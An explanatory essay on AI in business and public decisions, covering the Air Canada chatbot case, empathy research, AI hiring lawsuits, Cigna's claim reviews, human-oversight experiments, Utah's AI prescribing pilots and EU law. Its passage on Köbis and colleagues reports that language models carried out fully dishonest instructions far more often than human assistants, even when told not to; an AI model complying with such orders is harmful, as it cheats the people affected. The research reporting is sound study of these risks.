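The cause of the chatbot's error is still unclear. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may have come from a script that an employee wrote wrongly or forgot to update, which one edit would fix. If a language model produced it, the airline would have to test the chatbot repeatedly, because the model might give the right answer to one customer and the wrong answer to the next.

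The damages were too small to matter to an airline, but a chatbot can repeat the same error to everyone who asks. A human agent who misunderstands the policy misleads only the customers who reach that agent. If 1,000 customers had received the same answer and won the same damages, the airline would have owed about C$650,000.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

A company can also make a costly mistake about AI without following any advice from AI. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered customers' calls. It said the system had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week.

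The Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided it no longer needed the jobs. The employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

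To avoid this mistake, the managers needed to measure how much work was left for people. Checking the AI system's answers would not have prevented it, because every answer could have been correct. The number of calls is a poor measure of the remaining work. Suppose that staff handle 10,000 calls a week, which take six minutes on average, and an AI system takes over 2,000 of the simplest, which take three. The number of calls falls by 20%, but the work falls by only 10%.

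The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because the AI system might have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total rose by 3,000 for other reasons. Nobody could confirm this without the bank's call records. The bank could have avoided the dispute by waiting a few months to see whether its staff had time to spare. Reversing the decision saved the jobs, but 45 people had spent weeks expecting to lose them.

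### Why case reports cannot show how often this happens

People outside the companies exposed most of these mistakes. The studio's former shareholders sued Krafton, an academic read Deloitte's references, a customer kept a screenshot, and a union went to a tribunal. These cases don't show how often companies catch their own AI errors, because errors caught internally, such as an invented reference that a junior consultant deletes before a report goes out, rarely become public.

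Many failures also stay private. If the former owners of Unknown Worlds had accepted a smaller payment in June 2025, there would have been no trial, and the public would probably never have heard of Project X. The court learned much of what it knew from Kim's messages to colleagues about ChatGPT's answers. A chief executive who presents a chatbot's plan to the board as their own leaves much less evidence.

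Cases where AI advice turned out well are even harder to find. A chatbot may well have told another chief executive that a payment would be difficult to cancel, and the executive may then have paid it. Nobody would have sued, and the company would have had no reason to announce that its chief executive had considered breaking a contract.

Counting news stories about companies that made bad decisions because of AI advice cannot show how often this happens, even with a database that collects the stories. Suppose that 1,000 companies ask a chatbot for advice on a major decision. If ten of them (1%) make a bad decision because of the answer and half of those cases become public, readers see five stories. If 500 (50%) make a bad decision and only one case in a hundred becomes public, readers also see five stories.

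The stories also can't show whether the companies would have done better without AI. Executives tried to avoid paying earnouts long before ChatGPT, and airline staff sometimes give customers the wrong information. A fair comparison would need similar decisions that people made without AI, including those that went well.

A single well-documented case can still show that a safeguard is not enough. Kim had a warning from a senior colleague, the relevant clause of the contract and a correct answer from the chatbot, and a person made every decision. To learn how often its own staff make mistakes when using AI, a company would have to review a random sample of their AI-assisted decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

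## What happens to empathy when a system decides about people

A company reviewing its past decisions is more likely to notice the wrong ones than those that followed every rule and still treated someone badly. For example, an energy company might cut off a customer who missed two payments while her husband was dying. People often criticize automated systems for lacking empathy. The word covers several different abilities, and a business decision doesn't need all of them.

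### The parts of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts: understanding what someone thinks or feels, sharing the feeling, and being concerned enough to want to help (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). The energy customer also needs someone willing to make an exception. That is closer to discretion than to a feeling, but it is often what people mean when they complain that nobody showed empathy.

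A company can test three of these four. It can test understanding by asking a clerk or an AI system to summarise the customer's situation and letting the customer correct the summary. It can test concern by raising the stakes for the customer, keeping its own costs the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. It can test willingness to make exceptions by using pairs of cases that differ in one fact the rules don't mention, such as the dying husband. Shared feeling is harder to test because a company can only ask about it, and a language model can write a moving answer whether or not it feels anything.

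The energy company needs to understand the customer's situation, or it will mistake her for someone who never intends to pay. It also needs some concern for what happens to her, although a rule against cutting off heating in winter could partly replace that concern. Someone must also have the authority to make an exception. The clerk probably doesn't need to share her feelings, since a clerk who feels nothing by the fortieth call of the day can still give her three more months. Shared feeling can also make decisions less fair, because clerks may feel more for customers who resemble their own families.

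### The same words from a person and from AI

Most experiments on AI and empathy test AI's written replies rather than its decisions. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 for compassion on a five-point scale and the volunteers' 3.47.

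The comparison was slightly unfair to the volunteers. They are trained to help callers by telephone, where they can hear a voice and ask questions. Only five of them wrote replies, and these seemed no more compassionate than those of the five untrained people the researchers had picked as the best of ten. The readers were also judging replies to someone else's troubles.

Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, asked people to describe their own emotional experiences. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed they came from a person. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that this person had used AI, so a bereaved employee may feel less supported by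 a manager's condolences if they suspect a chatbot wrote them.

When a reply concentrated on understanding, people rated it almost the same whether it was labelled as written by a person or an AI, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. The label affected ratings more when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project at Stanford with 272 people and a newer model. The label made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, although both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average.

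These findings are compatible because Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared replies that differed in both wording and source, while Rubin and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only the supposed source. The crisis-line experiment shows both effects, because half of its readers knew who had written each reply. GPT-4 led by 0.83 points among readers who didn't know and by 0.38 among those who did. The labels therefore removed more than half of GPT-4's lead, but its wording still kept it ahead.

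People also like AI's replies better than their choices suggest. In four experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants knew the source in advance and chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. In the last experiment, 148 people described events from their own lives. They rated AI's replies only about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and about a quarter of them chose AI for most of their events. A company can't assume that every customer wants a person, but some want one very much. Nautilus reports an experiment in which 40% of people said they were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply, though fewer might actually do so.

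None of these replies came with a decision. An insurer can use AI to write kinder refusals without paying any more claims, and the kinder wording might even do harm. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. If 50 customers appeal after a blunt letter but only 30 after a sympathetic one, 20 more people go without money they are owed, and the insurer's satisfaction scores may improve.

### Why staff find algorithms unfair

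Employees judge a decision partly by how their employer reached it. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, asked 199 working adults about a company that was promoting or laying off half of its staff. Some read that managers had chosen the employees, and others read that an algorithm had. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the managers' process at 4.92 and the algorithm's at 4.21.

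They guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about seven and a half compared with six, but they thought it paid less attention to things like leadership and attitude towards clients. Newman and colleagues call this perception reductionism, the belief that an algorithm turns people into numbers and loses the context that explains the numbers. A saleswoman whose figures fell because she spent three months training two new colleagues would want her employer to know why.

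People objected to the algorithm even when it was given the context. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded videos to explain their achievements and difficulties. The reviewer was either a manager or an algorithm trained to evaluate the videos. Students rated the algorithm's review less fair, at 3.87 compared with 4.35 for the manager's.

The effect was much smaller among people with something closer to a personal stake. The researchers told 1,654 employees of a large university about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees had some reason to take it seriously because changes were coming. Those who read about an algorithm rated the process 3.35, and those who read about a human resources team rated it 3.52. What the process measured mattered more than who ran it. Ratings were 0.28 points lower when the description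 emphasised figures such as hours worked instead of qualities such as leadership, so a university would gain little by replacing its algorithm with a committee that counted hours. Employees were lukewarm about all four versions.

Adding a person at the end may not help much either. Another 189 people judged four schemes for setting bonuses. On average, they thought the two that started with an algorithm were less fair than the two that started with people, even though one of the algorithmic schemes let staff adjust each bonus by up to 10%. One of the human schemes also used an algorithm, but staff consulted it only after reaching their own view, so the same software can apparently seem fairer when people judge first.

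The experiments measured what people assume, because these descriptions included no information that the managers were biased or that the algorithm was less so. The title of the research suggests that people reject algorithms even when they remove bias. But an employee who has been passed over four times by the same manager might welcome an algorithm with evidence that it treats people equally. Newman and colleagues found that women and members of ethnic minorities, who might expect to gain most from less bias, did not react differently.

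### Job interviews with an AI recruiter

People who dislike the idea of an AI system may mind it less once they have dealt with one. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports on a trial of about 70,000 applicants, run with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes the jobs as entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

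Applicants assigned to AI interviews were 12% more likely to get an offer than those assigned to human interviews, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days. These increases are relative, so if nine in every 100 applicants received an offer after a human interview, about ten would after an AI interview. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would produce worse results.

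The 17% rise in retention is measured across all applicants, including those who never got the job, so it doesn't show that the AI found more loyal workers. Starts rose by 18%, so someone who started work after an AI interview was about as likely to stay for a month as someone who started after a human one. That is still a good result, because the firm hired more people from the same pool and kept about the same share of them.

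Nearly four in five applicants who could choose picked the AI interviewer, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They could book an AI interview sooner, and an applicant who needs a job may care more about that than about rapport, so the choice doesn't necessarily show that they preferred the AI's manner. Applicants rated the AI as less natural, about 7% of its interviews had technical faults, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Still, applicants interviewed by AI and by people gave similar overall ratings to the interview and the quality of the recruiter.

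An interviewer for a call-centre job needs to understand the answers and ask sensible follow-up questions, and AI did this well in the trial. The interviews didn't require it to share a feeling or bend a rule. People still made the hiring decisions, so the trial is consistent with Newman's finding that a process seems fairer when the algorithm supplies information to people who decide. A trial in which AI also rejected applicants would better test whether people mind AI making the decision.

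### People who let a machine cheat for them

Empathy can also restrain the person making the decision. A debt collector who has to mislead a pensioner by phone may refuse, or do it badly. A manager who only sets a collection target for a system never hears the pensioner. Staff at Andon Labs at least had to tell the shop worker about the dismissal themselves.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result. Higher reports earned more money, so a person who rolled a two could gain by reporting a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a program do it, which they controlled in one of three ways.

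The most explicit way to instruct the program was to write rules stating what it should report for each number on the die, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write down the lie. Other participants chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the program to learn from. The rest set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit and left the program to work out what to report.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. With written rules, the figure was about 75%. Cheating was more common when people chose the training examples, and most common when they set a goal, with only 12% to 16% being honest. The pattern was similar whether participants had to delegate or could choose to. Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to cheat when they can get a dishonest result without asking for one.

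The goal condition is hard to apply directly to business. In the die task, a program could raise profit only by misreporting, but a business can usually make money without lying. An executive who tells a pricing system to increase profit may expect it to find better prices, and has not asked for anything dishonest. Some participants may also have taken the profit setting as the researchers' permission to cheat. The money came from a research budget, and people might hesitate more if the program were cheating an identifiable customer.

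The comparison with written rules is more useful because the opportunity to cheat was the same and only the form of the instruction changed. It suggests firms should make managers write down what a system may not do. For example, a lender could require whoever sets a recovery target to approve the exact messages sent to borrowers.

Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to human assistants and to large language models. People did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from the assistants, but the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A specific prohibition made the models comply less often, but usually did not stop them entirely. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* draws the same contrast between people and machines. The models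 tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, a firm that replaces ten clerks with an AI agent loses ten people who might have objected to an order.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns whether staff could make exceptions to its predictions. The tool estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, such as in a nursing home, by comparing them with earlier patients. Its maker, naviHealth, belonged to UnitedHealth, which also sells Medicare Advantage plans. These are the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people. An estimate of 17 days may be right on average for people recovering from a broken hip but wrong for a woman who has an infected wound and lives alone up three flights of stairs.

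In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) describes the suit as a proposed class action that could cover thousands of people in 21 states. The complaint alleges that the company used an AI tool, nH Predict, to override doctors' judgement and stop paying for care, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the tool's estimates. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its medical staff, not the tool, decide coverage under Medicare's rules.

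The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure that spread again on social media in September 2026. The figure is the share of refusals that were reversed after patients appealed, and according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If UnitedHealth refused 100,000 claims, about 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for the rest, but many people who had just left hospital may have been too ill to appeal.

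In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients and failed to act in good faith. They argue that the policy documents promised decisions by clinical staff. Potter (2026) explained on 29 September, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, that the company has since had to hand over internal information. No court had by then ruled on whether the allegations are true.

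Those records could show how often staff departed from the estimates, which is the most important question. If staff approved longer stays whenever a patient's condition called for it, the tool was a guide, as UnitedHealth describes it. But infections and falls happen often enough that some patients must need more time than the average, so a human signature on each decision would mean little if hardly any stay differed from the estimate by more than a day.

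### Mobley v. Workday

Unlike UnitedHealth's patients, rejected job applicants may not know who refused them. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026), sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports the allegation that the software blocked Mobley before employers had considered the applications.

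According to the complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley applied. A recruiter probably didn't read the application, but the timing doesn't show that AI rejected it, or that Mobley's age was the reason. An employer can set a simple filter to reject everyone without a particular licence, and it would work just as quickly at night.

The court has so far decided who may sue and on what grounds. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, which could make it liable even though it hired nobody. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there. *Workday AI bias case moves forward,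 putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) calls the ruling a warning to employers, but Lin did not find that the software discriminates.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject wider classes that it says could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge," according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

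Workday may be right that one trial can't cover hundreds of employers with different settings. If so, each applicant would have to find out which settings a particular employer had switched on years earlier, and few could afford a lawsuit to do it. An applicant who doesn't know whether their rejection came from a person, a filter or a score also has nobody to tell that they spent the two-year gap in their CV caring for a parent.

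### Hurried and biased people

The human decision-maker in these complaints often sounds more patient than the ones people meet. A recruiter with 400 applications may spend seconds on each and never reach the sentence about the parent. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which clinicians judged answers to patients' questions on an internet forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers in their spare time and wrote much less. They may have lacked time more than sympathy, but a patient who gets a brief answer can't tell which.

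People also make biased decisions without AI. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Some had names common among white Americans, and others had names common among Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. If only human recruiters had reviewed Mobley's applications, prejudice might still have led to many of the same rejections.

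A system that learns from such recruiters' past choices can learn their prejudice too. But a company can test the system for prejudice more easily than it can test people. It can submit the same application twice, changing only the graduation date from 2015 to 1985, and see whether the score falls. It could repeat this 10,000 times overnight. A recruiter who saw the same CV twice would probably notice, and might score it differently at different times of day even if nothing in it had changed. Rejected applicants can't run this test themselves, because they don't have access to the system.

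None of this shows that a person would have refused the energy customer less often than a system would. But she could have explained about her husband to a person, and someone with enough time and authority could have acted on it. Automation could provide the time. Suppose a clerk handles 40 requests to pay late in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. If a system approved the 30 simplest, the clerk would have 48 minutes for each of the other ten. If the company instead gave the clerk 40 difficult requests a day, each would still get only 12 minutes.

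## Whether human oversight works in practice and what the law requires

A clerk with 48 minutes for a request can read the whole file. Doctors doing a similar job at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused more than 300,000 payments over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures come from internal documents that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained in 2023.

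### Review in name only at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx system checks each test or treatment on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs the refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

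One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna said in a public reply that PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no AI or algorithms. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment, and most patients owe nothing extra. It said a patient's doctor can also resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code.

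Both accounts could be accurate. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. But a high approval rate doesn't show that anyone read the refused claims. Cigna says its doctors review them, but it didn't address the 1.2 seconds in its reply. PxDx is too simple to count as AI by most definitions, so the case is evidence about human review rather than AI's accuracy.

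Cigna had a financial reason to have its doctors review claims quickly. At five minutes per file, 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours of doctors' time. At 1.2 seconds per file, they took 100 hours. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that a proper refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna could save money on such claims only if the review cost less than that saving.

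Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so its doctors would seldom learn of their mistakes.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed every refusal, but the former employees' account suggests that this gave patients little protection. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can even do harm.

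Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Policymakers know that an algorithm may be wrong or biased, so they let an agency use it on condition that a person checks its decisions. But most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. The condition therefore removes the main objection to the algorithm without removing the danger, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision.

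Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the explanation, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the system.

Trade-credit suppliers improved on a model's recommendations when they had information about a customer that the model lacked, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping for business. A private firm also has no public to vote on its software, but it could just as well be required to show evidence that its oversight works. Before an insurer relied on its doctors to catch wrongly refused claims, for example, it would have to give them some refusals it knew were wrong and count how many they caught. For a fair comparison, the insurer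 should test its old procedure in the same way, since people working without software also refuse valid claims.

### Making reviewers think first

Firms could meet Green's demand more easily if they had a method that reliably improved review. One popular idea is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

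Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions". The table shows the percentage of questions on which participants picked the right ingredient.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after an obstacle |
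|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

The obstacles reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, from 64% of answers when its suggestion appeared immediately to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed good advice less often. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% if they faced an obstacle first. In 1,000 decisions, the obstacles would therefore prevent about 48 mistakes and cause about 38.

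That trade-off makes sense for a firm if following bad advice costs much more than ignoring good advice. The firm also has to pay for the extra time, since a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 decisions. The three obstacles had similar effects, so the experiment is no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the system more complex with an obstacle but did not find the task harder.

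Many AI tools write a plan before they start work, so a reviewer can question the approach early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, one group had to answer questions about what the plan assumed, and a second group about what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

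Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. For example, a plan to rank customer complaints by how often they occur assumes that the most common complaint matters most, and a manager might notice this only when asked. Combining these questions with what-if questions seemed to add no benefit and may have made things worse. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that let its staff choose might end up with the less effective kind.

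### Explanations and summaries

Explanations are a less intrusive remedy. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave half the participants the AI's reasons for its advice. Those participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the others. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations raised accuracy, apparently by making people agree with the AI more often rather than by helping them recognise its mistakes. Agreeing more often helped because the AI was right three times out of four, but it would do harm if the AI were usually wrong.

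Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, correctly in 9.7% of all cases and wrongly in 20.8%, so human review reduced accuracy from 75% to about 64%. In terms of the review formula, they corrected 39% of the AI's errors but overturned 28% of its correct outputs. Even the group with the most information was right only 67% of the time.

A firm can also change what reviewers see first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to be positive and others to be negative.

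On a five-point scale, an AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points if they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. People also tended to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%.

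This suggests that an insurer should show a claims handler the file before the AI summary if it wants an independent opinion, though this would lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save. The experiment also measured influence, not accuracy. A good summary of 400 reviews may be a better guide than the four reviews a shopper happens to read, so reducing its influence could make some decisions worse.

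### Learning from results

In most experiments, people never find out whether the AI's advice was right, so they have little chance to learn when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this makes human review look worse than it needs to be. Their reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, covers the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's comparison of people, AI and the two together. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on results. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

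The table compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A positive Hedges' *g* means the combination did better.

| Condition | Hedges' *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

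Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can find out whether the advice was right. If an AI keeps calling applicants safe because of a "stable address", a loan officer who keeps seeing such applicants default can learn to discount that reason, but one who never sees the results may accept it because it sounds sensible.

The evidence for this is still weak. The result for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or more capable participants. Shaw and Nave did vary feedback, but only together with a reward for right answers.

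Feedback is harder to provide in a business, where results may take years or never arrive. A firm can mix old cases with known outcomes into a reviewer's work and reveal the answers afterwards. Ten such cases a week, at six minutes each, would take each reviewer an hour. The firm could also use them to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. A bank's test cases would still leave out the applicants it refused, because it doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

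### What Utah's staged review can detect

Utah is testing a scheme that reduces human review as an AI system builds up a record. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's AI system write first prescriptions for acne without a visit to the doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

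The first stage can prevent harm, whereas the later ones can only reveal it. How much they reveal depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the doctor recognises. If a share *e* of prescriptions is wrong, the doctor checks *n* of them and recognises a share *d* of the errors, then:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *ed*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table shows this chance for a perfect doctor and for one who recognises 30% of errors, the share assumed earlier for a typical reviewer.

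| True error rate | Perfect doctor, 100 patients | Perfect doctor, 500 patients | 30% doctor, 100 patients | 30% doctor, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99% | 60% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 3% | 14% |

The scheme therefore catches common errors but tends to miss rare ones. If the AI overlooks a dangerous allergy in one patient in 1,000, even a perfect doctor will probably find no such error in the first 500 patients. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because a patient whose skin becomes irritated can usually stop using the cream, but the scheme would be a poor way to approve an AI that prescribed blood thinners.

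Checking 500 patients at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, a small effort for what it reveals. The weekly sample takes less time but catches fewer errors. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks 20 of them. On average, the AI issues about 20 wrong prescriptions for each one the doctor sees. If the doctor recognises 30% of the errors in those 20, the AI issues about 67 wrong prescriptions for each one caught.

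A new version of the AI might make different mistakes, so the company should return to the first stage after a major update. Doctors will miss some errors however many prescriptions they check. If they see only the photographs and answers the AI received, they can't know about a medicine the patient forgot to mention. Contacting some patients a month later would reveal problems that doctors can't find by checking prescriptions.

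An earlier pilot in Utah, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows why it matters whether checks are counted across all drugs or separately for each class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate checks for the first 250 patients and later checks for the next 1,000. The system covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, instead describes checks on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. This would be a much stronger test, because an AI that handles blood-pressure pills well might still make mistakes with antidepressants.

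John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to that pilot in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by doctors put patients at risk. His concern is reasonable, but patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor are also at risk. To compare the two risks, Utah would need to follow similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

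The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract with Nolla, deals with accountability more directly by making Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Without this rule, the company might have been able to leave patients with the risk or blame the doctor who checked the sample. Nolla still saves money if its doctors find few errors, so outside checks matter. The contract allows Nolla to share data with state-vetted auditors.

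### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

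A firm might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

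The ruling is about how much influence the score has, not how accurate it is. A bank whose staff follow 999 out of 1,000 scores will struggle to show that people make its decisions, even if the scores are very accurate. Overriding more scores to look independent could easily make the decisions worse, as the arithmetic of review shows. A bank that lets applicants explain their circumstances to someone who can change the result would have a better defence, and would catch some errors that can't be seen from the score.

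The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers systems that only advise people. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or price life and health insurance, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

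The EU postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary demand forecast or a chatbot's advice on strategy is usually outside the high-risk category.

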